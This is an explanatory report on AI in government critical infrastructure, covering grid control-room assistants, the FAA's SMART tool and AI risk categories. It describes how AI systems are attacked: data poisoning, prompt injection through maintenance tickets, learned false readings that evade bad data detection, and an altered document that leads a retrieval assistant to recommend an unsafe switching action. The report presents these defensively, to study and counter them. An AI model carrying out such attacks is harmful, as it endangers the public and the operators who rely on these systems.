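# AI in government critical infrastructure: failures, attacks and defensive design

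## What critical infrastructure is and what AI changes in it

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. It includes electricity, water, transport, communications, hospitals and banking. The United States recognises 16 sectors, which also include dams, nuclear reactors, emergency services and government facilities. The government agencies and private companies that run these systems are adding artificial intelligence to them, for tasks ranging from predicting when a generator will need repair to helping pick targets for air strikes.

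AI is more familiar in enterprise deployments, where an organisation uses it in its own business processes and a failure mostly harms that organisation and its customers. If a retailer's chatbot promises a discount that does not exist, the retailer pays for it. The same technology may fail in other ways, or do more damage, when a power grid or a benefits office depends on it. Anyone assessing the risk before such a system goes live needs to know how large that difference is and what causes it.

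US law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. This definition is broad enough to cover some of the statistical forecasting and automatic control software that engineers ran in power stations long before ChatGPT. The newer types are machine-learning models, which find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer; large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to text; and AI agents, which plan and take actions through software tools without approval of each step. American documents may also call these technologies "super intelligence". According to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling executive agencies to use that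 term in place of "artificial intelligence", for the same technologies.

In January 2024, the US federal agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector completed risk assessments that identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. Most of the common uses involved predictive AI, and the sectors had mainly adopted it for work that was already partly automatic, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. They expected more complex functions to come later. These assessments are now old. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for new guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives examples that include agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, autonomous vehicles, and AI that manages data centres through an emergency without overloading the local utility.

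### What governments own and what they regulate

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) notes that federal agencies operate many of America's critical infrastructures and that private companies own and operate many others. The armed forces and intelligence services run their own computer systems, which HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* describes as the government's most sensitive. These systems have separate security rules, which the president rewrote in June 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration runs air traffic control, and benefit offices, tax authorities and courts are themselves part of government. Civilian agencies also have a less visible estate of more than 8,000 owned or leased buildings, including laboratories, hospitals and ports of entry, each with its own heating, power, water and door-lock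 systems.

Thousands of public utilities, private utilities and rural cooperatives supply electricity. In San Francisco, the supplier is Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a private company. For judging risk, private operators like PG&E count as government infrastructure, because the state regulates their services and cannot function without them.

A government can order its own agencies to deal with a bad AI system, but with a private operator it must legislate, regulate or persuade. US federal policy has relied a good deal on persuasion, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* records mixed views on how well partnerships with private operators have worked. In 2025 the Trump administration abolished the legal framework under which companies and government had discussed infrastructure problems in confidence, and in early 2026 it was still considering a replacement.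 Government ownership does not guarantee strict rules either. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reported in October that an industry group was still asking for binding baseline security standards for the control equipment in federal agencies' own buildings.

### From the sensor to the business network

That control equipment is operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and signals. Its basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures, for example, the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the correction, the level changes, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. In manual mode, people compare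 the reading with the target and decide on the correction themselves.

A utility has many of these loops, and engineers commonly draw the whole system as a stack, called the Purdue model, with the physical process at the bottom and the offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the stack to show where AI fits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote this December 2025 guidance with seven other cyber agencies. The nine agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

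Level 0 contains the field devices, which are the sensors and actuators connected directly to the physical process. They supply the data used to train AI models to recognize normal operation. Level 1 contains the local controllers. The most common type is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and commands actuators. Some recent PLCs run a lightweight pretrained model that flags unusual readings, balances load or helps keep the equipment in a known safe state.

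People first become involved at Level 2, where operators supervise a single process or production line, using control software and screens to watch readings and change settings. Predictive models at this level check incoming data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. Level 3 supervises a whole site. It includes the historian, a database of past readings that models use to predict which machines will need maintenance. Other models at Level 3 recommend actions to operators.

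Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, which handle email, planning, purchasing and engineering paperwork. The agencies place LLMs and AI agents at these levels, where they help with workflows and may analyse data that operators export from the levels below. Software that combines OT data with office data to look for intruders also belongs here.

The usual pattern is therefore predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5. The agencies' reason for keeping LLMs out of the lower levels is that these models can hallucinate, that is, produce plausible but false answers, and almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions. The agencies' table shows where AI can be used, but it mixes established uses with potential ones, so readers can't use it to count where AI is already deployed.

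Real plants are also less neatly layered than the stack. Separating the levels improves security because an intruder who gets into the email system still has to cross several boundaries to reach a pump. CISA and its partners observe that some vendors now build AI into OT devices, and that these features may need an internet connection to work. If a Level 1 controller relies on its maker's cloud service, that outside connection bypasses every boundary above the controller. This enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an adversary can enter or influence a system.

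### Safety and security, failure and attack

Engineers in this field distinguish safety from security. Safety means preventing physical harm, such as injuries, explosions and river pollution. Security means protecting information and the systems that hold it, and has three classic parts: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the information), integrity (outsiders cannot alter it) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). Office security programmes usually rank them in that order, but for OT, NIST puts safety first, followed by availability, integrity and then confidentiality.

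The two aims can conflict. A login screen that locks after three wrong passwords is good security in an accounts department, but in a control room it could keep an operator from reaching a critical switch during an emergency.

A system can also be unsafe even when it is secure against attackers. Suppose a utility trains a model on five years of readings from a generator and then replaces the turbine. The readings change, and the model's warnings become less reliable even though nobody has attacked it. This is model drift, in which a model loses accuracy because conditions no longer match its training data. A criminal could produce much the same symptom through data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. LLMs are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model reads, such as a maintenance ticket,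 and the model treats that text as instructions.

A failure state is a particular way in which a system can stop working properly, with or without an attacker. Drift and poisoning may look identical to an operator, since in both cases the warning does not come. They need different responses, because retraining corrects drift but does not remove an intruder who still has access to the data. An attacker can also time a failure for the worst moment, such as the coldest night of the year, when an accidental failure would rarely occur. The agencies say that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new failure states, and that operators should include these in their emergency procedures along with a fallback, the older automation or manual procedure that takes over when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

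How quickly an AI failure causes harm depends on what the AI is allowed to do. Advisory AI recommends actions for a person or another system to carry out, while controlling AI acts on the system directly. A maintenance model that can only read the historian, the database of past operating data, is advisory, and its mistakes can lead to needless or missed repairs. When a model adjusts control settings directly, a problem can escalate before anyone in the control room notices, which is why CISA urges caution with such AI.

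An advisory system can become a controlling one without anybody deciding that it should, through automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. This happens when an operator approves every recommendation because there are two hundred of them in a shift and the last thousand were right. Skills also fade, so people who have not run a plant by hand for years may be unable to do it when the model fails.

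### The three risk categories of the Department of Homeland Security

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, published safety and security guidelines for infrastructure operators. It sorted the risks of AI into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation.

The first covers any adversary who uses AI as a tool, whether or not the victim uses AI. CISA has warned that attackers use AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. The scripts exploit familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices that anyone can reach over the internet. AI therefore makes an old kind of attack quicker and easier, though how much easier is hard to establish. *SoK*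 (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to January 2026, found the strongest evidence for AI that assists a human attacker and weaker evidence for AI that breaks into infrastructure unaided. Models have improved a great deal since the studies it covers.

The same review illustrates attacks on AI systems with an invented but realistic case. A transmission company gives its staff an AI assistant that searches manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An adversary alters one of these documents without touching the assistant itself. During a disturbance, the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe, and a tired operator who is short of time carries it out.

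A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is an example of the third category, and it involved no attacker. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks the company for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in so fast that a backlog formed. Some cars waited, which added to the jams. Waymo says it designed the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted it to its present fleet size. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile phone networks also failed, and warns that cars could lose contact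 with their remote staff.

DHS's third category is broad. *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists poor maintenance, too much or too little reliance on AI, statistical bias, and brittleness, meaning that a system works well until conditions move slightly outside what its designers expected. Any of these can cause harm without an attack, so an operator who prepares only for attacks that use AI has covered only one of the three categories.

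Thapa and colleagues argue against sorting risks by the direction of attack because it hides how problems spread. A cascade is a local failure that spreads to other systems through their dependencies. NIST gives an example that does not require AI, in which an electric utility loses the microwave link it uses to monitor its grid. Without monitoring, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance trips other parts of the grid, and the blackout then reaches refineries, water treatment works and pipelines.

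In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw, even if they aren't connected to each other. AI could make these failures more likely because many operators may rent the same model from the same company. The evidence is still thin. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept for their review, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 dealt with how failures spread from one system to another.

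### Proposed differences from enterprise deployments

There are eight reasons to expect AI in government infrastructure to carry risks that an enterprise deployment lacks or has in a milder form. They are hypotheses to check against the cases. Some may depend more on whether the AI is used in physical machinery or office software than on whether a government or a company runs it, since a private chemical plant can also kill people and also runs on old equipment.

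1. Failures can cause physical harm. An error in an office system usually delays some business, whereas a control system moves water, current or vehicles, and a wrong command has effects that no one can reverse by restoring a backup.

2. Users cannot switch provider. A company with a bad AI product loses customers, and that pressure is weak where there is one grid or one tax office. After the December blackout, which left some people without power for up to three days, customers and politicians demanded an end to PG&E's monopoly, as KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis* reported. They could complain, but they could not take their custom to another grid.

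3. The operator has a duty to keep the service running. A shop can take a faulty tool offline for a week, but a water utility that does so must still deliver water, so it needs a fallback that works. In May 2026 CISA asked operators to plan for weeks or months of safe operation while cut off from outside networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Few seem close to that. In a SANS Institute survey that The IT Nerd cites, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

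4. The equipment may be decades old. Office hardware lasts three to five years, while OT commonly lasts 10 to 15 and can exceed 20. Old controllers may lack the memory for added security software, and their makers may no longer issue repairs for known flaws, so a new AI system can end up depending on machines that nobody can properly protect.

5. Sectors depend on one another. A mistake in one service can become an outage in another whose managers had no say in the first one's choice of AI. The San Francisco fire began as an electricity problem and was a traffic problem within hours.

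6. Governments have coercive power over people. A state can stop a family's income, detain someone, or drop a bomb, and the person on the receiving end never agreed to deal with the system and cannot walk away from it. An error may therefore do serious harm even where no machinery is involved.

7. Secrecy limits outside testing. Anyone with an account can probe a commercial chatbot and publish what goes wrong, but independent researchers cannot do that with a classified targeting system. Utilities have reasons for secrecy too, because their network diagrams stay useful to an attacker for years.

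8. Some adversaries are states, and they can wait. A criminal gang generally wants its money soon, while a government may want a foothold to use in a war that has not started. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*, reports a CISA official's concern that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to China, is seeking lasting access to OT. Other groups do not wait. Hackers with ties to Iran have already disrupted PLCs in several US sectors and caused financial losses, according to Edwards (2026), in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*. An attacker may need neither patience nor AI: when hackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states in 2026, Greig reported, many of the devices had default passwords or none at all.

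## Electricity: AI models and assistants in a grid control room

A power grid stores very little energy, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Control room staff maintain this balance. Some control rooms belong to individual utilities and others to regional grid operators such as the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which directs the flow of electricity over lines that PG&E and other companies own.

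### Seconds, minutes and days

An imbalance between supply and demand shows up first in the frequency of the alternating current, which in North America should stay very close to 60 cycles a second. The frequency drops when a power station fails, because the remaining generators slow down slightly, and rises when a large customer suddenly disconnects. Automatic controls, which long predate machine learning, correct small deviations within seconds by raising or lowering the output of certain generators. Operators watch the result and step in when the automatic correction is not enough, for instance by ordering another power station to start or, in the worst case, cutting off some customers.

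Substations send readings of voltage and power flow to the control centre every few seconds. Some readings are slightly wrong and others never arrive, so a program called a state estimator calculates the condition of the whole grid that best fits the readings it receives. Other programs use this estimate. Contingency analysis simulates the loss of each major line and generator in turn to check that the rest of the grid could carry the load. Economic dispatch finds the cheapest mix of generators that can meet demand without overloading a line. An error in the estimate therefore affects the calculations operators use to decide what to do next.

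Control room staff also plan hours and days ahead. A large power station may need most of a day to start, so staff forecast tomorrow's demand, wind and sunshine and decide in advance which plants to switch on, a step called unit commitment. They also decide when owners may take lines and generators out of service for repair. Alarms come in while they do this work. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that even regular weather can cause many alarms, and a storm brings more when staff have the least time to read them.

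### Where AI has come in

Forecasting is an obvious use of AI because utilities have years of demand and weather records to learn from. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning for more accurate forecasts and for real-time recommendations to operators. Both uses are advisory, but staff schedule power stations around the forecasts, so a bad forecast can still leave the grid short of power the following evening.

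Power grids already detect faults quickly without AI. When a tree falls on a line, a device called a protective relay detects the fault and trips a breaker within a fraction of a second. Engineers are starting to use AI for the work before and after a fault. In a March 2026 webinar, the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, presented trials in which AI agents check whether relays have the right settings, and a prototype in which ChatGPT diagnosed a fault from a screenshot of the electrical waveform (EPRI, 2026). Both tools advise engineers. However, a wrong relay setting can go unnoticed for years, so bad advice about settings may cause trouble long after people have forgotten its source.

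Faster simulation would let operators check far more combinations of failures. In a grid with 10,000 components, simulating the loss of each one takes 10,000 runs, but simulating the loss of every pair takes about 50 million. MeriTalk reported in November 2026 that researchers at Argonne and other US national laboratories had developed an AI model that, in demonstration projects, did computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. At that speed, simulating every pair would take about as long as 12,500 ordinary runs. The model supplies information and does not operate the grid.

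The newest AI tools in the control room are assistants built on LLMs, and CAISO has the clearest example in daily use. CAISO runs California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. In that second role, it receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service, and another 200 for transmission lines. Roughly 3,000 outages are active at any time. Staff need to check every request because a careless approval could remove a line while its backup is also under repair. Reviewing one day's outages takes them about 40 hours in total.

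These figures come from Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that sells CAISO its assistant (*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*). The project began in July 2025 as a pilot, the first of its kind at a US grid operator according to Smart Energy International (*California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, 2025). OATI interviewed more than 200 CAISO staff over several months, then trained the tool on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures (Latitude Media, *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*). Two CAISO officials, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, promised that the tool would only advise and that operators would make the final decision (*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*).

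Khuhro writes that the assistant was in production by 2026. Each night one AI agent checks more than 500 of the next day's outage requests in under eight minutes. It compares them with the grid model, likely market effects and past outages, and its report is ready before reviewers start work. Another agent answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. Some agents start automatically in response to events, but they still produce only analysis and advice. The article reports how much time the tool saves but gives no error rate, so another utility could not learn from it how often the tool misses a dangerous combination of outages.

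EPRI has a public demonstration of an assistant called aLLarMa, which lets operators ask about alarms in plain English. It keeps operational data separate from the language model, and EPRI says its built-in guardrails eliminate hallucinations. This design can prevent made-up voltage readings, but the model still writes the explanation, which can be wrong even when the reading is correct. In 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions to the tool, which until then had mostly found and explained alarms.

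Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that LLMs invent kinds of grid data that do not exist and sometimes ignore instructions. Their design therefore has LLM agents call conventional power-flow software for the calculations. Khuhro writes that the agents also run contingency analysis again on any action they recommend.

None of these systems opens a breaker or changes a generator's output. AI that controls equipment directly is more likely to appear in the field, where some local controllers already use small models to balance load.

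### Drift, false alarms and fading skills

EPRI argues that grids suit machine learning because they run around the clock and many operating conditions recur, which gives a model plenty of examples. A model is less reliable on a day unlike any of those examples. In Texas, a typical winter peak in demand was 57 gigawatts, and planners put an extreme one at 67. Demand peaked at 69 gigawatts during the storm of February 2021, according to Kroposki. The planners' estimate did not come from an AI model, but a model trained on milder winters would also have had no such day to learn from.

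Demand can also change permanently, which causes model drift. Household demand follows the weather and the time of day, and a forecasting model learns that pattern. A data centre may draw as much power at three in the morning as at noon, then cut its demand within seconds. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main grids, issued its most serious level of alert about computing loads. It warned that these loads could increase exponentially over the next four years and called for immediate action on how companies model, monitor and control them (NERC, 2026). Cuthrell (2026) reports in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* that in some events more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load dropped off the grid in seconds, faster than operators can respond. This is comparable to losing a large power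 station, except that it leaves the grid with too much power instead of too little.

With 3,000 outages active at once, the western grid's layout also changes slightly every day, and new lines and generators change it permanently. A model that predicts power flows from past patterns may do well on most days but badly when an unusual set of lines is out of service, which is when operators need it most.

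*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that forecasts electricity prices with a low average error can still mislead operators about how much reserve power they need. Errors also differ in severity. If a forecast is too high on an ordinary day, operators pay for generators they did not need, but a forecast that misses a shortage can leave the grid without enough reserves.

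Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy for drift. However, a model that updates itself continuously from the live grid may change its behaviour before anyone has tested the new version, and each update is another opportunity for data poisoning. The engineers on Khuhro's panel preferred to collect feedback from operators and validate changes first. That is sensible, but it leaves the model out of date for a time after the grid changes.

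False alarms are a problem even for a model that works as designed. Suppose a model makes 10,000 equipment checks a day and one item really is faulty. The model detects 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of sound equipment. The average day then looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty equipment | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Sound equipment | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |
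| Total | 100.98 | 9,899.02 | 10,000 |

The model gives the right answer in 99% of its checks, but it raises about 100 false alarms for each real one because sound equipment is so much more common than faulty equipment. Staff would get an alarm every 14 minutes, day and night. Investigating them at five minutes each would take more than eight hours a day.

Catching more faults would barely help, since a model that caught every fault would still raise 100 false alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. A second check could do nearly as well. If it also flags 1% of sound equipment, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, only about one false alarm a day will pass both.

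That condition is hard to meet, because two models that read the same broken sensor will probably make the same mistake. CISA suggests training staff to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they see and hear themselves. It also tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the rate of real faults before they judge a model's performance. False alarms distract people and wear them out, and an operator who has dismissed a hundred in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

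The opposite danger is automation bias. According to CISA, people who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information whenever the AI misses it. Their manual skills also fade, and new staff may never acquire them, because people learn partly through routine work. For example, an analyst learns which pairs of lines must never be out together by reviewing thousands of outage requests, and a new analyst who sees only the requests an assistant has flagged may not learn this. This loss of skill is plausible, but CISA gives no measurements of it.

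Assistants could also help train operators. Khuhro reports that today's operators often have less experience of novel conditions. EPRI's alarm tool has a setting for novices that gives more context with each answer, which might help. But reading a good explanation is different from deciding without one, which operators will have to do when the assistant fails.

### False readings that agree with one another

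An attacker can mislead a control room by falsifying the readings it receives, whether or not the control room uses AI. The main defence is a consistency check that has been part of state estimation for decades. The estimator assumes that

z = h(x) + e

where z is the set of readings and x is the true state of the grid, meaning the voltage at each bus (a junction where lines, generators or customers connect) and its timing relative to the others. The function h gives the readings that physics predicts for that state, and e is the small random error of the meters. The estimator searches for the state x̂ whose predicted readings come closest to the real ones. What remains unexplained is called the residual. The standard check, known as bad data detection, adds up the squared residuals of all the meters:

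J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂))² / σᵢ²

Here σᵢ is the usual size of meter i's error, so a discrepancy from a precise meter counts for more. The software raises an alarm when J exceeds a threshold. The check works because a grid has more meters than it strictly needs, and the extra readings have to fit with the rest.

Suppose 100 megawatts arrive at a junction on one line and leave on two others, 60 on one and 40 on the other. If a broken meter reports 75 instead of 60, the incoming and outgoing totals no longer match, and J rises. If an attacker changes the 60 to 75 and the incoming reading to 115, the totals match and J stays low. Bad data detection tests only whether the readings are consistent with one another and with the physics of the grid, so it cannot detect false readings that meet both conditions.

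On a real grid, the false readings have to be consistent across many junctions. Attackers who calculated them directly generally needed to know the grid's layout, the electrical properties of its lines and the positions of its sensors. Machine learning weakens this requirement because a model can learn from old readings what a consistent set looks like. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, tested this approach on six simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses. They used real demand patterns from Pittsburgh and gave the meters random errors of 2%. Their model learned from 1,440 past snapshots of each grid and had no data on the lines' electrical properties.

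The alarm threshold was set so that about 5% of honest readings would exceed it. At the standard size of change, 95.1% of the sets of false readings passed, so the check flagged them almost exactly as often as it would flag honest ones. The pass rate was 97% for the smallest changes and 92.4% for changes 30 times as large. A detector trained on past data did no better, passing between 94.6% and 98.4%. False readings passed less often when the model producing them had less data to learn from or could alter fewer meters, and the pass rate fell sharply below a certain number of meters.

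A defensive experiment from October 2026 found a weakness in forgeries of this kind. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested three published attack methods on simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses. The standard check caught at most 5% of the false readings, but those readings fit the laws of physics better than real readings would. Real meters have random errors, and a model trained to reproduce past readings learns the predictable part and smooths away much of the rest.

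Standard bad data detection misses these false readings because it raises an alarm only when J, the measure of mismatch between the readings and the grid model, is too high. Liu and colleagues added a lower limit, so a suspiciously good fit also raises an alarm. Their test caught up to 99% of the false readings, with about as many false alarms as the standard check. It doesn't need to be trained on example attacks, and it needs no new meters because control centres already calculate J.

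These attackers are assumed to have modest knowledge but considerable access. The adversary in Liu and colleagues' experiment has past readings but no model of the grid, and can replace readings in transit between the substations and the control centre. Gaining that access would take a deep intrusion into a utility's communications. The past readings may be easier to obtain because, as Xiao and Weng point out, outside analytics companies increasingly process them. CISA likewise warns that gathering operational data in one place, as AI projects often do, gives attackers material for planning more precise attacks.

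The 99% result is also limited, because Liu and colleagues tested the attacks only as published and left out attackers who know about the new test and adapt to it. The danger is that false readings show an operator spare capacity on a line that has none, and the operator uses it. Both experiments were simulations that measured whether false readings would get past a check, so they do not show how often a misled operator would go on to cause a blackout.

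### Small changes that mislead a learned model

Learned models have a further weakness, which researchers first studied in image recognition. A model may take in thousands of numbers, each with a small effect on its output. An attacker can change the output by shifting many of these numbers in the right directions, each by too little to notice. The model can then give a picture a different label even though it looks the same to a person.

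The harm depends on what the model is used for. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, a misled forecasting model can cause operators to schedule too little generation, a misled maintenance model can let a machine fail without warning, and a misled intrusion detector can let an attack through. If a misled model controls equipment directly, it may make the grid unstable.

Grid readings are harder to manipulate in this way than pictures because they have to obey the laws of physics. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a comparison in which the same technique was used on both. Stronger changes to images quickly fooled the model while the picture still looked much the same. The technique seldom worked on grid readings, because the altered readings stopped agreeing with one another and the conventional check raised an alarm first. Utilities therefore have good reason to keep the conventional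 check when they install a learned detector.

Researchers have since altered attacks to get past both the learned detector and the conventional check, although the alterations that evade detection most reliably also tend to weaken the attack. Training a detector on known attacks helps against those attacks, but a patient adversary can study a fixed detector for months and look for a way round it. An operator can rotate among several detectors, or slightly alter the electrical properties of some lines, so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. Altering the lines has an operating cost, but Zografopoulos and colleagues report that combining the two methods allows smaller changes to the grid.

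All these defences rely on physical laws that relate the grid's readings to one another. An assistant that answers questions using manuals and maintenance tickets lacks this protection, because those laws don't constrain what the documents say.

### A scenario: the altered document

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of an altered document involving an assistant that finds relevant passages in a transmission company's documents and uses an LLM to write an answer from them. CAISO's tool works in a similar way. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan recommend this method because it ties answers to source material that people can verify, which reduces hallucination.

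The adversary could get in through a supplier that sends the company documents or model updates. The altered text might contain a prompt injection or just a false statement. In a hypothetical example, a damaged transformer is limited to half its normal load until it is repaired, and the adversary deletes this limit from the engineers' notes.

Nothing happens until a storm takes out a line and alarms fill the control room screens. An operator asks the assistant how to relieve another line that is close to overloading, and it recommends a switching action that sends more power through the transformer. This would be good advice if the transformer were healthy. The answer matches the company's procedures and cites a genuine company document, so checking the citation would reassure the operator instead of exposing the problem. The operator accepts the recommendation because they are tired and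 short of time.

A citation shows where a statement came from, and here the source is false. Basing answers on documents protects against a model making things up, but it also carries any error in the documents into the answer.

Conventional software might catch the mistake. If the assistant ran contingency analysis on its recommendation, as in the Pacific Northwest design, it would find any line the switching would overload. But the analysis uses the equipment ratings in the grid model, so the action will pass if nobody has entered the transformer's temporary limit there. The scenario is therefore most plausible for facts that exist only in documents. A false statement about whether a line is in service would be easier to catch, since breakers report their positions.

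The risk also depends on how much time people have to question a recommendation. CAISO's nightly review of next-day recommendations gives them hours, while the operator in the scenario has minutes. The same assistant could be fairly safe for planning maintenance and much riskier in an emergency. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan expected their tool to support real-time decisions as well, with operators keeping the final say. Having the final say throughout does not help the operator in the scenario.

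The damage could spread beyond one transformer. Thapa and colleagues describe how such an action could put more stress on neighbouring systems while other tools reuse the same false information. Finding the cause could take a long time, because anyone reading the control room's records would see that the operator followed the company's written advice, and the company and its supplier might each expect the other to investigate. Until someone finds the altered document, the assistant will keep giving operators the same recommendation.

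## Air traffic and roads: AI planning tools and the outages around them

Air traffic managers, like grid operators, have to fit demand to a capacity that changes from hour to hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs 22 en route centres, which direct planes at high altitude over the United States, and approach facilities, which direct them near airports. Controllers at both talk to pilots and keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Traffic managers plan further ahead. When a storm or a shortage of controllers reduces the number of flights a region can take, they reroute some flights and hold others on the ground.

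In 2026 the FAA gave its air traffic managers an AI planning tool. Three days after it extended the tool to the whole country, a telecommunications failure stopped departures at every US airport. The FAA says the tool was not involved in the failure.

### SMART and the path of a recommendation

The tool is called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). It combines 200 streams of data on controller staffing, traffic volumes, flight paths and the weather, among other things (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and helps planners find other routes before congestion builds up. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a cloud-based planning layer that updates its forecasts through the day and works alongside the agency's existing systems. Transportation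 Secretary Sean Duffy told CBS News that the software would flag conflicts up to 45 days ahead and suggest moving individual flights by a few minutes (Quartz, 2026).

Bad weather is one area where the FAA hopes to gain capacity. WTVF's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* explains that the agency currently blocks off airspace around storms in large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often have narrow gaps that aircraft could safely use. SMART predicts how the weather will affect traffic over time, so planners can route flights through the gaps.

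FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send suggestions to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Managers at those facilities decide whether to act on them. SMART is therefore an advisory AI tool, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence, a start-up, a 12-year, $875 million contract, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The company had made software for dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. The contract also covers a replacement for the FAA's ageing traffic flow software, and MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* describes SMART as an enhancement within that replacement. Traffic managers may therefore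 find it hard to stop using SMART in a few years, even though today it only adds to their existing software.

### From Washington to the whole country in 50 days

The FAA says it needs SMART to plan for capacity shortages, because the system has historically responded to them as they occur. Bryan Bedford, the agency's administrator, described this change to a Senate committee as moving from tactical to strategic management. Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data, so they may not discover a conflict between their plans until a plane is at the gate or already flying. The airlines' trade association supports the project.

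SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 with flights at Washington's three main airports. At the launch, Duffy promised a slow rollout and suggested that travellers might not notice much change by Christmas, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. On 10 November, the FAA announced it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centres.

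As evidence of success, the agency said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. In total, that is 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons, from fewer than four reroutes a day. These figures do not show how many recommendations managers rejected, whether an experienced planner would have found the same routes without SMART, or whether a shortcut for one flight delayed another. The trial also did not cover the summer thunderstorm season or the winter, when planning is hardest.

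On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked for a pause on SMART, the FAA's AI tool. They wanted to see safety evaluations, including how it would perform in severe weather or equipment outages, and to know who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reported that they also asked about an initial 90-day evaluation. If the 90 days began at the launch, the FAA expanded SMART nationwide 40 days before the evaluation was due to end.

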